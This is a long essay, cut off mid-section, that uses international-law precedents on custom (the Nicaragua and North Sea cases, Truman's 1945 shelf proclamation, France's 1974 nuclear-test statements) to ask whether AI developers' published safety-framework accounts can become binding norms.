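# Publicly reasoned self-compliance as a route to binding AI norms

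## How published conduct can turn into a binding rule

Governments and companies sometimes promise in public to limit what they do, and later explain in public how they have kept the promise or why they have departed from it. The United States gave such an explanation in the 1980s. It had ratified the Charter of the United Nations, which forbids states to use force against one another, and had accepted the same principle in later declarations. Nicaragua then sued it before the International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, over American support for the contra rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan ports. American lawyers agreed in writing that the Charter's ban on force was also customary law. The government defended its conduct only as collective self-defence, the right to help another state that has suffered an armed attack. In 1986 the Court rejected that defence and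 counted American acceptance of the ban among the evidence that the ban was law for every state.

The American explanation is an example of a self-compliance account ("account" for short), which is a published, reasoned explanation of how an actor meets a commitment it made itself, or why it departs from it. AI developers write accounts too. Several have adopted safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, that state which dangerous abilities they test their models for and which safeguards they will then apply. In later documents, they explain how they applied the frameworks. Whether a company's published explanations can turn its own promise into a binding rule for others depends in part on what "binding" means.

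A commitment binds in law if a court or a government can enforce it. It binds in practice if the actor would lose so much by abandoning it, in customers, staff, allies or trust, that it keeps the commitment even though nobody could force it to. A commitment can bind in one of these ways without the other. Governments regularly lay out red carpets for visiting heads of state, and a government that stopped would cause offence, but no court would hear the complaint. A state can also break a treaty that binds it in law and suffer little for it. A practice is a de facto standard when most of the relevant actors follow it and expect each other to, although no law requires it. International lawyers have had to work out when a de facto standard becomes law, because much of international law began as one.

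### How states make custom

Customary international law, or custom, is unwritten law that binds states. It arises from their general practice when they accept that practice as law, so it has two elements. State practice is what states do and say officially, and *opinio juris* is their acceptance that the practice is legally required or permitted. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts whom the United Nations General Assembly elects to develop and codify international law, set out how to identify custom in sixteen conclusions, which it explained in *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). The conclusions are not binding. Their weight depends on the sources behind them and on how states receive them, but they follow the case law closely and summarize it conveniently.

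A rule of custom requires both elements. Practice that states do not accept as law is only usage, however widespread, as with rolling out the red carpet. A belief that something is the law, without any practice to support it, is what the Commission calls "mere aspiration". Whoever claims that a rule of custom exists must find evidence for each element separately, and may not infer that states feel obliged simply from the fact that they act alike.

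Much of this comes from a dispute over the North Sea seabed, which the International Court of Justice (1969) settled in terms that lawyers still use. West Germany disagreed with Denmark and the Netherlands about how to divide the continental shelf, the submerged extension of the land. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted the equidistance method, which draws the boundary so that every point on it is equally far from the two coasts. The German coast curves inward, so this method would have given Germany much less seabed than its neighbours, although the three coastlines were of comparable length. Because Germany was not bound by the 1958 convention that provided for equidistance, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that states had adopted the method so widely that it had become custom and therefore bound Germany.

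The Court answered with a test. For a treaty rule to grow into custom within a short time, state practice must be "both extensive and virtually uniform", it must include the practice of the states whose interests the rule specially affects, and it must show a general recognition that a legal obligation is involved. Denmark and the Netherlands could point to some fifteen boundaries on their side. The judges went through the reasons why these proved little:

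- More than half of the states concerned were parties to the convention or soon became parties. They were presumably applying the treaty, so their conduct was no evidence of a rule outside it.
- The remaining states might have chosen equidistance for any number of reasons, convenience among them. The judges found "not a shred of evidence" that these states thought themselves obliged.
- Almost all the boundaries ran between coasts that face each other, where the method divides the seabed fairly. The dispute was about neighbours on the same coast, where it may not.

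The second point most undermines the hope that repeated conduct will become law. The Court added that even many more such instances would not have been enough, because states perform many acts almost invariably but only out of courtesy, convenience or tradition.

The judges also doubted that the equidistance article was the kind of provision that could become a general rule. States had to seek agreement before using the method, the meaning of its exception for "special circumstances" was still in dispute, and states could enter reservations, opting out of the article when they joined the treaty. The Court thought the power to opt out might not, by itself, have prevented the rule from becoming custom, but that it made this considerably harder. By analogy, the same reasoning applies to promises that companies write for themselves. Some safety frameworks contain an escape clause that lets the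 developer loosen its safeguards, for instance when a competitor lacks equivalent ones. Other developers can easily copy such a promise, but the copy would include the same permission to loosen safeguards.

Practice can be "virtually uniform" without being perfectly consistent. The International Court of Justice held in the Nicaragua case that it is enough for states in general to act in line with the rule and for others to treat departures as breaches. By contrast, the Commission recalls an older dispute over fishing waters in which some states had adopted a ten-mile limit and others a different one, so the ten-mile limit never acquired the authority of a general rule. No fixed period has to pass, but the Commission insists that some time must, and it rejects the idea of "instant custom".

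Which states take part matters more than how many do. The Commission calls states "specially affected" when they are particularly involved in an activity or are most likely to be concerned with the alleged rule, and it treats their participation as indispensable. Establishing a rule on navigation requires looking at coastal states and the states whose flags ships fly, and establishing one on foreign investment requires looking at both the countries that export capital and those that receive it. Being powerful does not make a state specially affected. A rule on training advanced AI models would presumably need the practice of the few countries where the leading developers work. By analogy with foreign investment, it would also need the practice of countries where the models are used and can do harm.

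A state's failure to object to a practice may serve as evidence that it accepts the practice as lawful, provided that the state knew of the practice, had time to respond, and had interests at stake that called for a response. A state that does not want to be bound by an emerging rule can become a persistent objector. It must object clearly while the rule is still forming, make its objection known to other states and keep it up afterwards. The rule then does not apply to it for as long as it maintains the objection. The Commission's example is the territorial sea, the belt of water under a coastal state's control. When a limit of twelve miles was gaining support, some states that favoured three, four or six miles opposed it and were not prepared to have the wider belt enforced against them. An objection made after the rule has formed has no effect, and if a significant number of states object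 early enough, no rule forms.

Practice has to be known to other states before it can contribute to custom, so conduct that a government keeps secret cannot help form a rule until it comes out. An official report can serve as practice and also as evidence of the legal views behind it, provided that whoever relies on it examines the two separately. According to the United Nations commentary, the clearest evidence of *opinio juris* is an express public statement on behalf of a state that custom permits, prohibits or requires a given practice. According to the same commentary, a government that follows a practice while stating that no rule requires it may cancel the effect of its own conduct. So if a ministry publishes forty pages on how carefully it reviews its weapons, but describes the review throughout as a matter of policy, it has supplied practice without *opinio juris*. Practice that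 goes against a state's clear interests, or that is expensive for it, is more likely to reflect a sense of legal duty.

### Why the stated reason matters

The International Court of Justice came close to a theory of self-compliance accounts in 1986. It said that a state whose conduct seems incompatible with a recognised rule confirms the rule, rather than weakening it, if the state defends itself by appealing to an exception contained in the rule. This holds whether or not the exception really covers what the state did.

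A government that pleads self-defence concedes that its conduct would otherwise be unlawful, which it would not do if it offered no legal defence. It also invites others to answer on the same terms by disputing whether there was an armed attack, and both sides of that dispute assume that force is banned.

The same judgment sets two limits on this effect. First, the Court refused to treat a rule as custom merely because states declared that they recognised it, and required confirmation in practice. Second, not every reason a state gives for its conduct confirms the rule. A state that relies on a new right, or on an exception nobody has claimed before, may help change the custom if other states share its view in principle. American officials had at times defended intervention abroad for reasons such as a country's domestic policies, its ideology or the level of its armaments. The Court classed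 these as statements of international policy. Because the United States had not put them forward as claims of law, they neither confirmed the rule against intervention nor began to alter it.

The passage can fairly be criticised as too generous to governments, because a state could break a rule repeatedly, issue a legal defence each time, and have its conduct counted in support of the rule. The Court partly met this objection by also asking whether conduct was in general consistent with the rule, and a defence published alongside a hundred breaches would not meet that condition. The passage also concerns a *recognised* rule, which makes it harder to apply to AI. A justified departure can help to preserve a rule that already exists, but when a company explains why it departed from a promise that only it has made, there is no general rule for the explanation to confirm.

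The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer offered an argument that does not depend on an existing rule, in a 1995 article called "Giving Reasons". In outline it runs as follows:

1. An actor decides one case and states a reason for the decision.
2. A reason picks out some feature of the case, and other cases can have the same feature.
3. Whoever offers the feature as a good reason in one case implies that it is a good reason wherever it occurs.
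4. So the actor is committed, unless some stronger reason turns up on the other side, to decide later cases with that feature in the same way.

If this is right, a published account turns a single decision into a rule of sorts. Judges' reasons seem to work this way. Emily Sherwin, discussing Schauer's views in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, notes that modern judges openly admit to making law for future cases when they explain their decisions. She adds that they make law even when they lay down no explicit rule, because others can deduce later outcomes from their reasons.

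The second step is weak because a developer can give reasons so specific that they are unlikely to apply again. Suppose a developer has promised to let outside testers finish their work before it releases any model, but then releases one early. It explains that the testers' building flooded on the Tuesday before the launch, that two of thirty tests remained, and that a particular hospital was waiting for that model. All of this may be true, but no later release is likely to share all of these features, so the explanation will probably never constrain the developer. The developer also has not committed to waiting when there is no flood, so next time it could release early because of a strike or a trade fair without contradicting itself.

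A defender of Schauer could reply that a flood justifies breaking a promise about testing only through a more general proposition, such as that a developer need not wait for testers whom an accident has stopped. Once the developer states this proposition, it is committed to accepting the same excuse from itself next time, and it will look foolish if it condemns a rival for using it. If it does not state the proposition, it has described the circumstances of its decision without justifying it. This seems correct as an account of what a reason is, but it does not help outsiders much, because nobody can compel a company to state the proposition, and a company that does state it chooses how broadly to phrase it.

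A published reason can also be too broad. A company could say "the benefits outweighed the risks" about almost any release it wanted to make. In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, a later review of a book on precedent, Schauer argues that the maxim that like cases should be treated alike is close to an empty tautology until someone supplies a substantive criterion of likeness. A published reason likewise constrains its author only if it includes a criterion by which a stranger could tell whether the next case is like the last.

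In court, other people help to set the criterion. The losing side reads the judge's reasons as broadly as the words allow, and later judges decide how widely those reasons apply. In the Nicaragua case, the criterion existed before the dispute. The right of collective self-defence required an armed attack, and the United States could not redefine that requirement while pleading self-defence. A company that writes and interprets its own promise, exception and explanation has no such check, but it can create one by fixing its exceptions in advance, in terms that others can test.

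Even a narrow reason might restrain the person who has to write it. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, write that lawyers expect judges who must give written reasons to think more deliberately and, because others will read those reasons, to stay closer to legal norms. This psychological claim is independent of Schauer's argument about what a speaker is logically committed to.

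### What a company's conduct counts for

Under the fourth of the 2018 conclusions, only the conduct of states and international organisations can count as practice that forms custom, so a developer's conduct does not. The Commission's commentary lists transnational corporations among the excluded actors. Even if every AI company tested its models in the same way for twenty years and sincerely believed that international law required it, that alone would not create a customary rule.

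Companies may still play an indirect part by prompting or recording state practice, and private conduct can matter to the extent that states endorse it or react to it. The Commission treats even the International Committee of the Red Cross this way. The Committee's official statements on the laws of war may play an important role in shaping what states do, but they are not themselves practice, and a company is unlikely to be treated more favorably. A private body's conduct does count in one narrow case, when a state's law empowers it to exercise governmental authority and it is acting in that capacity. A developer that only sells its models to a ministry would not qualify. Government guidance to the private sector is itself state practice, however, so a company's testing method could enter the record of state practice through a regulator that recommends it to other companies.

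Outside custom, a developer's promise can still become binding on others by imitation, legislation, litigation or the pressure of reputation.

Imitation usually comes first. Rival developers adopt a similar promise because their customers or their own researchers want it, or to forestall regulation. If enough of them do so and come to expect it of each other, the promise becomes a de facto standard. The North Sea judgment is a reason not to treat it as more than that, since firms that act alike for commercial reasons give no sign of feeling bound. Domestic law is less demanding. In negligence cases, courts consider industry custom when deciding how much care was reasonable, whether or not the firms believed they were under a duty.

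Legislation can turn a voluntary practice into a duty in one step, even if the practice is not yet general. A legislature may require every developer to publish a safety framework, or to follow the one it has published, as California has done in SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. This route also has a weak connection with custom, because statutes count as state practice. The Commission gives the practice of a central government more weight than that of a federation's constituent units, so a Californian statute is weaker evidence of the position of the United States than an act of Congress would be. Developers' compliance with the statute is not *opinio juris*, because they are obeying domestic law.

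Courts may act even where no legislature has. A company's published statements can become the basis of a claim that it misled the public, as in California's 2026 lawsuit over OpenAI's published assurances. A judgment of this kind would apply only to that company's statements, though it would show other companies that they might be held liable for theirs. States can bind themselves more directly under international law, without a treaty, by making a public statement called a unilateral declaration. Whether such a statement is binding depends heavily on its wording and setting, as France's 1974 and the United States' 2022 promises to stop weapons tests show. Companies have no equivalent in international law, so their promises must become binding through contract law, consumer protection law and the like.

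Reputation can bind a developer without any official, but only in the practical sense. It works through customers, employees, journalists, investors and competitors who read a published account and remember it. Their leverage depends on the quality of the reasons, which was also the difficulty with Schauer's argument. Readers can hold a developer to a statement that it will not release a model above a specified level of ability without a specified safeguard, but they can do little with a statement that it takes risk seriously. Developers therefore have a motive to write vaguely, and the motive grows as the account attracts more attention.

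No international court has recognised a rule of custom specific to AI, and the Commission has not identified one. General custom still applies to states that use AI. The ban on force, for example, covers an attack whether a person or a program selects the target. A rule specific to AI would need both practice and *opinio juris*, since the Commission takes that requirement to be the same in every field of international law. A possible example is a rule that states must make developers test powerful models for dangerous abilities before release. Legislatures that have moved in this direction, including California's, have made domestic law, and there is no sign that they thought international law required it. A government that presents such testing as a voluntary arrangement with industry supplies evidence against the rule, because practice that states feel free to follow or disregard does not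 contribute to custom.

A smaller group of states might form a binding rule sooner. The Commission accepts that custom can exist among as few as two states, and that they can be linked by a common interest or activity instead of geography. In principle, the few countries that host the leading developers could form a rule among themselves. The test is stricter, since each state in the group must have accepted the practice as law, and the rule would not bind anyone outside the group.

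## The 1945 American claim to the continental shelf

Until 1945, a coastal state generally controlled only a narrow belt of sea off its shore, and the high seas beyond it were open to everyone. In September 1945 the United States claimed the oil and minerals under the seabed far beyond that belt, and published its reasons. By 1969 the International Court of Justice considered such rights so well established that a coastal state has them without claiming them. The American statement shows how one government's published reasoning can become law for others, though it was not strictly a self-compliance account, because the United States was asserting a right and not explaining how it had kept a promise.

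### What Truman claimed, and on what grounds

In *President Truman's Proclamations on U.S. Policy Concerning Natural Resources of Sea Bed* (1945), Harry Truman declared that the United States regarded the natural resources of the continental shelf off its coasts as "appertaining to the United States, subject to its jurisdiction and control". He made no claim to the water above, which remained high seas with free navigation. Where a neighbour shared the shelf, the two states would settle the boundary together "in accordance with equitable principles". The proclamation did not define the shelf, but American officials took it to end where the water was 600 feet deep. Press reports of the time, such as Papers Past's *Oil Under Sea*, put the area at about 750,000 square miles.

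Truman gave four grounds for thinking it "reasonable and just" that the nation next to a shelf should control its resources:

- Nobody can extract or conserve the resources effectively without cooperation and protection from the shore.
- The shelf may be regarded as an extension of the land mass, and so as naturally belonging to it.
- The resources are often the seaward end of a deposit that begins on land.
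- A coastal nation must, for its own protection, watch closely what others do off its shores to extract them.

None of these grounds is unique to the United States. Truman wrote of "the contiguous nation", so on Schauer's argument about reasons he committed his government to accepting the same claim from any other coastal state. Outsiders could also check the limits of these grounds. Geology determines whether a stretch of seabed continues a country's land, and even if it does, that gives the country no right to the fish above it.

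Truman issued a second proclamation, about fisheries, the same day. The United States would set up conservation zones in the high seas off its coasts. It would regulate them alone where only Americans had fished, and by agreement where others had fished too. He conceded the same right to other states if they recognised American fishing interests off their coasts.

The government consulted other countries before announcing the claim. In *Resources of the Continental Shelf and Coastal Fisheries*, Secretary of the Interior Harold Ickes (1945) and the acting secretary of state advised President Roosevelt to sound out Canada, Newfoundland, Mexico, the Soviet Union, Britain and Cuba first. They had already talked to neighbours about fish, but had not raised the seabed with anyone. According to a U.S. State Department record, American diplomats then told the Soviet embassy that they hoped Moscow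 would adopt a similar policy at the same time.

The British objected only to the fisheries policy. *Memorandum of Conversation*, by the State Department official Eugene Dooman (1945), records a British diplomat's fear that "an ultra-nationalistic European country" might invoke the American principle to claim control of fishing on the high seas. When Dooman asked about the shelf, the diplomat guessed that London had "very little interest in the matter". In his formal reply to the embassy, Dooman (1945) explained that the North Sea had no fishery comparable to Alaskan salmon, which only Americans had developed. Anyone who invoked the policy there would need reasoning "too oblique to be convincing". He was counting on the published grounds to limit who could copy the claim.

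### The claims that followed

Mexico claimed its continental shelf thirty-one days after Truman claimed the American one. The U.S. State Department's reply, *The Acting Secretary of State to the Mexican Ambassador*, welcomed the declaration as resting on the same long-range considerations as Truman's. Richard Young (1948) counted six states that had followed the American example within three years, "with certain notable modifications of their own", and called Truman's proclamation a "marketable concept". Edwin Cosford's *The Continental Shelf 1910-1945* later put the number of states at about twenty-four.

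Latin American states modified the American claim considerably. Argentina had issued a first decree in January 1944, before Truman, and in October 1946 it claimed sovereignty over both its shelf and the sea above it. According to *Latin American Territorial Waters*, an article in the *San Diego Law Review*, the 1946 decree relied on the geological unity of shelf and land and on the biological development of the waters. Chile and Peru went further in 1947. Both their texts appear in the International Court of Justice's *Texto oficial del fallo sobre el diferendo marítimo Perú-Chile*, a 2014 judgment on the sea boundary between them. Chile's president cited the American, Mexican and Argentine declarations, called the justice of such claims "indisputable", and proclaimed sovereignty over the shelf at any depth and over the sea, with immediate control out to 200 nautical miles. He added two reasons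 of his own, that Chile already mined coal under the sea and that its narrow territory tied its life to the sea more than any other country's. Less than six weeks later, Peru issued a decree that cited the same three declarations and Chile's as proof that the right was "practically admitted in international law".

Truman had not claimed sovereignty or any of the water above the shelf. Chile and Peru used his act as a precedent but dropped most of his reasons, because the shelf off their coasts is narrow and they mainly wanted to protect fish and whales. In 1952 they joined Ecuador in the Santiago Declaration, which extended their "exclusive sovereignty and jurisdiction" to at least 200 miles. The three governments reasoned that they had a duty to secure their peoples' subsistence, and that the older zones were too small to conserve the marine life on which it depended. The reasoning had to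 change, as Dooman had predicted, but this did not deter them as he had expected.

Unlike Truman's claim, these claims met resistance. Peru's filings with the International Court of Justice (2009) include a British diplomatic note of February 1948, and in 1955 the three Santiago states agreed on a joint answer to American and British observations on their declaration. In 1948 talks with Britain on a seabed text, U.S. State Department officials refused to write "sovereignty" and insisted on the 1945 wording, "jurisdiction and control", chiefly because their fisheries colleagues did not want to depart from it. The U.S. State Department (1954) said that Peru's claims "find little support elsewhere" and that the United States could not recognise them.

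The 200-mile claims eventually succeeded in a weaker form. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea allows every coastal state an exclusive economic zone of up to 200 miles, with rights over the fish and other resources but without sovereignty over the water.

### What became law and what did not

A committee of the American Branch of the International Law Association (1950) reviewed the national claims and reported a "total absence of objection" to Truman's shelf proclamation, but its members disagreed on whether the claim was already custom. Meanwhile the International Law Commission had begun drafting articles on the shelf, with the help of a two-volume United Nations collection of national laws on the high seas. An early draft, reprinted by the American Branch of the International Law Association (1952), defined the shelf by whether the depth of the water allowed exploitation.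 The Commission thought that a depth of 200 metres would be enough for all practical needs.

The 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf combined the two ideas by defining the shelf as running to a depth of 200 metres, or further where exploitation was possible. Article 2 gave coastal states exclusive rights to explore the shelf and exploit its resources. Article 6 contained the equidistance rule for boundaries between neighbours. Thirty-nine states had joined by 1969. West Germany had signed but never ratified, so in the North Sea dispute the judges had to ask which parts of the convention bound a state outside it.

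The International Court of Justice acknowledged that Truman's proclamation was neither the first nor the only such instrument, but called it "the starting point of the positive law on the subject". The proclamation's main doctrine had prevailed over all rival theories and now stood in Article 2 of the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf. The judges held that a coastal state has rights to the shelf from the beginning, without having to proclaim or use them, because the shelf is a natural prolongation of land over which the state is already sovereign. Truman's argument that the shelf extends the land mass had become the legal basis of title.

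The Court's theory does not fit the history well. If the right had always been inherent in owning a coast, jurists before 1945 would hardly have needed competing theories about it. The theory is still useful, because under it a state loses nothing by claiming late and so has no reason to race its neighbours.

Denmark and the Netherlands tried to derive equidistance from the same doctrine. They argued that if the shelf belongs to the nearest coast, only an equidistance line can divide it correctly. The judges rejected this inference because owning an area does not settle exactly where it ends. States can exist with undefined land frontiers, as Albania did when it joined the League of Nations. Prolongation and nearness can also conflict, because on a curved coast an equidistance line may give one state seabed that is a continuation of another's land.

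The drafting history supported the same conclusion. The Commission had considered several methods, including arbitration and lines perpendicular to the coast, before it consulted a committee of hydrographers, who reported in 1953. The Commission asked the hydrographers about the sea just off the coast, where a distorted line does little harm. They chose equidistance from four suggested methods, warned that it would sometimes be inequitable, and said it could also be used for the shelf. The Court called this origin "almost impromptu" and dismissed the later theory of nearness as an "ex post facto construct".

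The judges found further evidence in the fact that states could opt out of Article 6 but not Articles 1 to 3, which covered the shelf's outer limit, the coastal state's rights and the freedom of the waters above. Since no state can exempt itself at will from general custom, the judges inferred that the drafters had regarded only those three articles as existing or emerging custom. Germany's public statements might show that it accepted shelf rights, but not that it accepted a method of dividing the shelf.

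Shelf rights had a public justification from the start, and states had repeated the claim for years before the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf. Equidistance began as a convenient technique, and its advocates supplied the legal theory afterwards. The boundary rule that lasted was the one in Truman's proclamation, and in 1969 the International Court of Justice told West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands to negotiate their boundaries on the same equitable principles.

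### Why the claim spread so quickly

Other governments' silence did much to establish the American claim, but silence counts as acceptance only from states with interests at stake, and few had any in 1945. Truman described extraction as "already practicable" or soon to become so, but few countries could drill far offshore, so hardly any foreign company stood to lose. Chile and Peru claimed the seabed and the sea above it in the same documents, and the maritime powers directed their sustained opposition at the claims to the waters, where other nations' ships already fished.

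That comparison does not show whether states accepted the claim quickly because of its published reasons or because it harmed no one's interests. The part of the claims that fitted Truman's grounds won quick acceptance, and the part that needed other grounds waited decades, but the first part also took nothing from other states. The reasons seem to have done little to spread the claim. Argentina had moved first, and Chile and Peru cited the fact that a great power had made a claim but did not use its geological argument. The reasons mattered more once lawyers had to say what the rule was. In 1969 the International Court of Justice relied on the idea of prolongation to reject both the argument for equidistance and Germany's argument that each coast should receive a "just and equitable share", since the shelf already belonged to the coastal states and so was not theirs to divide into shares.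 The absence of opposed interests better explains how quickly the claim was accepted, and the published reasons better explain the content of the rule.

### Rules that enlarge powers and rules that restrain

The shelf rule is a poor model for a safety norm in one respect, which may matter more than any other. Every state that copied the rule gained something by doing so. Mexico gained its shelf whether or not Argentina claimed one. A developer that promises not to release a model without a certain safeguard immediately loses time and sales, while much of the benefit goes to other people.

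Suppose ten developers are considering a safeguard. Each developer that adopts it loses 10 units and gives all ten, itself included, a gain of 3. If all ten adopt it, each gains 30 and loses 10, ending up 20 ahead. If only one does, it gains 3 and loses 10, ending up 7 behind. Whatever the others do, each developer is better off by 7 if it refuses. A state that claimed its continental shelf, however, came out ahead even if no other state did the same, so other states could copy the American claim without agreement, monitoring or trust.

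When a state claims a new power, silence from those who might lose by it suggests that they accept the claim. Silence after a promise of restraint isn't evidence of acceptance, because nobody protests when someone else holds back. Restraint is also harder to interpret than a claim. A developer that has not released a model may be cautious, or the model may not be ready. A custom of restraint therefore depends much more on express statements that the restraint is a duty.

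The U.S. government's conduct in 1945 supports the objection, since it offered its reasoning freely to others where this restricted it little. American fleets fished off other countries' coasts, so a general right to fishing zones would have restrained them, and Truman attached conditions to such zones. In its reply to Mexico, the U.S. State Department commented only on fisheries, and would recognise Mexican zones only if Mexico gave adequate recognition to American fishing interests. One of its officials expected American fishermen to protest vigorously if Mexico taxed them.

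The shelf rule also grew in the direction its beneficiaries wanted once it was in place. Kevin Baumert's *The Continental Shelf Beyond 200 Nautical Miles* (2024) describes how the definition evolved through custom and treaty up to December 2023, when the United States announced the outer limits of its shelf under the modern version. The states interpreting the rule all stood to gain from a wider shelf, whereas developers interpreting a safety norm would often gain from a weaker safeguard.

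A defender of the analogy can fairly reply that the shelf rule restrained states, since each gave up the freedom to drill off other coasts. But each also received its own shelf in exchange, and few had been about to drill off anyone else's. The Court held that nobody may exploit a shelf without the coastal state's express consent, even if that state leaves it unused. The United States, with its large oil industry, plausibly gave up more than most. Truman's limits on his own claim also survived, because the article protecting the freedom of the waters above the shelf was one of three closed to reservations.

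Restraint might spread in the same way if it came with something that rivals wanted, such as protection from liability for developers that adopt a given safeguard. Without such an exchange, climate change is the closer comparison, since a state that cuts its emissions bears the cost while the whole world shares the benefit. In *Will Climate Change Be the Next Grotian Moment?*, Michael Scharf (2024) asks whether custom could form rapidly on climate too. A "Grotian Moment", named after the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, is a fundamental change that speeds up the formation of custom. The claim to the shelf became law quickly, but it did not require most states to give up anything they were using, whereas a rule on emissions would.

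## French and American promises to stop weapons tests, 1974 and 2022

States sometimes promise restraint without asking for anything in return. In 1974 French leaders announced that France would stop exploding nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and the International Court of Justice held that these statements legally bound France. In April 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in certain missile tests, and by 2023 another 34 states had made the same promise. The American promise spread widely, but unlike the French one, which bound only France, it probably has no legal force.

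### What French officials said

In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each asked the Court to declare French atmospheric tests in the South Pacific unlawful, so that France would have to stop them. The French government answered by letter that the Court had no jurisdiction, and it sent nobody to the hearings. It went on testing, but in June 1974 its officials began to talk about moving the tests underground. In the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), the judges set out what they had said:

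- On 8 June the president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground explosions once that summer's series was over.
- On 10 June the French embassy in Wellington wrote that the summer's atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events".
- On 25 July President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing told a press conference he had made it clear that "this round of atmospheric tests would be the last".
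- On 16 August the defence minister said on television that the government had done its best to make the 1974 atmospheric tests the last.
- On 25 September the foreign minister told the United Nations General Assembly that France had taken steps to test underground from the following year.
- On 11 October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. A journalist remarked that he had left out "in the normal course of events", and he agreed that he had.

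None of these officials mentioned a legal obligation, and the government maintained throughout that its tests broke no rule of international law. The judges still held, by nine votes to six, that France had bound itself.

The International Court of Justice reasoned that a state is legally bound to do what it publicly declares it will do if it intends the declaration to bind it. The state need not receive anything in return, and no other state has to accept the declaration or even reply to it, because a promise that depended on a reply would not be unilateral. Whether officials speak or write makes no essential difference. The obligation rests on good faith, the principle that also requires states to keep their treaties. Other states may trust a public declaration and then insist that the state that made it respect it.

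In France's case, the judges gave most weight to the president, whose public statements as head of state are acts of the French state. They took his words together with those of his ministers, so no single statement had to contain the whole promise. French leaders had addressed the world and had to assume that other governments might rely on what they said. The judges disregarded the phrase "in the normal course of events", because the president had not used it and the defence minister had admitted leaving it out. They also found that France had not reserved an arbitrary power to reconsider its promise.

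Australia had gone to court to end the tests, and France now had a legal duty to end them, so the judges found nothing left to decide and never ruled on whether atmospheric tests were unlawful. Establishing the duty did not require proof of general practice or *opinio juris*, as a rule of custom would have, but the duty applied only to France. The judgment placed no new obligation on China, which was also testing in the atmosphere.

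### Whether France meant to bind itself

Judge de Castro, one of the six dissenters, accepted in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge de Castro* (1974) that French leaders seriously intended to stop atmospheric tests. But he distinguished announcing a programme from making a promise, and a morally binding promise from a legally binding one. He held that an obligation limiting a state's freedom needs clear evidence, and he saw no sign that France wished to create one owed to the whole world with the force of a treaty. He thought it more likely that the French government regarded its statements as political than that it meant to give up the tests even if national defence later required them.

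Parts of the French statements support de Castro. The foreign minister said only that tests were going underground, and the defence minister's assurance in October covered only 1975. In July the president was explaining that his ministers already knew of the decision. Australia's attorney-general told the Senate in September that in legal terms his country had "nothing from the French Government" to protect it from further tests. The judges answered that another state's reading could not bind them. They had also held that statements limiting a state's freedom should be interpreted restrictively, which is hard to reconcile with finding a permanent ban in these remarks. They decided without reopening the hearings, so neither government argued before them about what the later statements meant.

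The American international lawyer Thomas Franck (1975), in *Word Made Law*, welcomed the decision but wanted a different test. He thought a statement should bind if an official who appears to have authority makes an express commitment, and states with an interest at stake could reasonably take it as one. Courts would find this test easier to apply because words and audiences are easier to examine than motives. But it does not easily justify the 1974 result, because Australia had a strong interest and found no commitment in the statements it examined. Franck himself observed that the Court had relied on the French words while Australia and New Zealand had not. He also noted that France might well have ignored an unfavourable ruling. By finding a promise, the judges avoided that confrontation and gave Australia and New Zealand roughly what they had asked for.

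### How narrowly judges read such promises

A frontier dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali tested the limits of the 1974 ruling. In April 1975 Mali's president told a news agency that his government would comply even if a mediation commission decided that the frontier ran through Bamako, Mali's capital. Burkina Faso argued that this remark made the commission's proposals binding on Mali. Mali called it a witticism of the kind people make at press conferences. A chamber of the International Court of Justice (1986) sided with Mali. The judges wrote that everything depended on the state's intention, and that they had to be especially cautious about a declaration addressed to nobody in particular.

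They also explained that France could hardly have negotiated a settlement with Australia and New Zealand without weakening its claim that the tests were lawful, so a unilateral statement was the only way it could commit itself. Mali and Burkina Faso, by contrast, could have signed an ordinary reciprocal agreement to accept the commission's findings, but had not.

France did not resume atmospheric testing, but in June 1995 its president announced a final series of eight underground tests in the South Pacific. The 1974 judgment had allowed for a return to court if its basis were "affected", and New Zealand asked the court to reopen the case on that ground. It argued that its concern had always been radioactive contamination from testing of any kind, and that underground tests had already contaminated the sea to some extent. In *Request for an Examination of the Situation in Accordance with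 Paragraph 63* (1995), the International Court of Justice dismissed the request by twelve votes to three. The court reasoned that France had promised to stop atmospheric tests, so only a return to those would have affected the judgment. It therefore refused to consider the effects of the underground tests or the growth of environmental law since 1974.

The reason France had given in 1974 did not help New Zealand either. Officials had said that France was moving its tests underground because of the stage its weapons programme had reached. Under Schauer's argument, this reason could commit France only in similar cases, and it had nothing to do with contamination. If the president had said that France was stopping because fallout endangered its neighbours, New Zealand could have argued that the same reason applied to leaks from underground tests. The judges might still have relied on the literal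 promise, but the French government would have found it harder to defend the new series.

The International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006) turned these cases into ten short rules, with examples. The ones that matter most here concern authority, wording and withdrawal:

- Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind their state by virtue of their office. Other officials can do so only if the state has authorised them, and only within their own field.
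- A declaration creates obligations only if its terms are clear and specific. In case of doubt, the interpreter reads it narrowly, starting with the text and then turning to the context and circumstances.
- A state may not revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. Whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on any terms in the declaration about ending it, on how far others have relied on it, and on whether circumstances have changed fundamentally.

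A declaration also imposes nothing on other states unless they clearly accept it, so Truman's 1945 proclamation did not by itself bind anyone else.

Other governments' reactions count as evidence of what a declaration means. In April 1995 the five permanent members of the Security Council made statements about nuclear weapons at the Conference on Disarmament. States without nuclear weapons doubted that the statements were binding, and the Commission thought the wording justified their doubts. The Commission also conceded that it is often hard to tell whether a declaration binds a state because of what the state intended or because of the expectations the declaration raised, so it did not settle the disagreement between de Castro and Franck.

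### The American pledge of 2022

On 15 November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites with a direct-ascent anti-satellite missile, which flies from Earth to its target without first entering orbit. The collision created at least 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track, and the seven people on the International Space Station had to shelter in their return craft. Fragments were still threatening the station in October 2022, according to *Towards a Ban of Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Weapons Tests* (Carpanelli, 2023).

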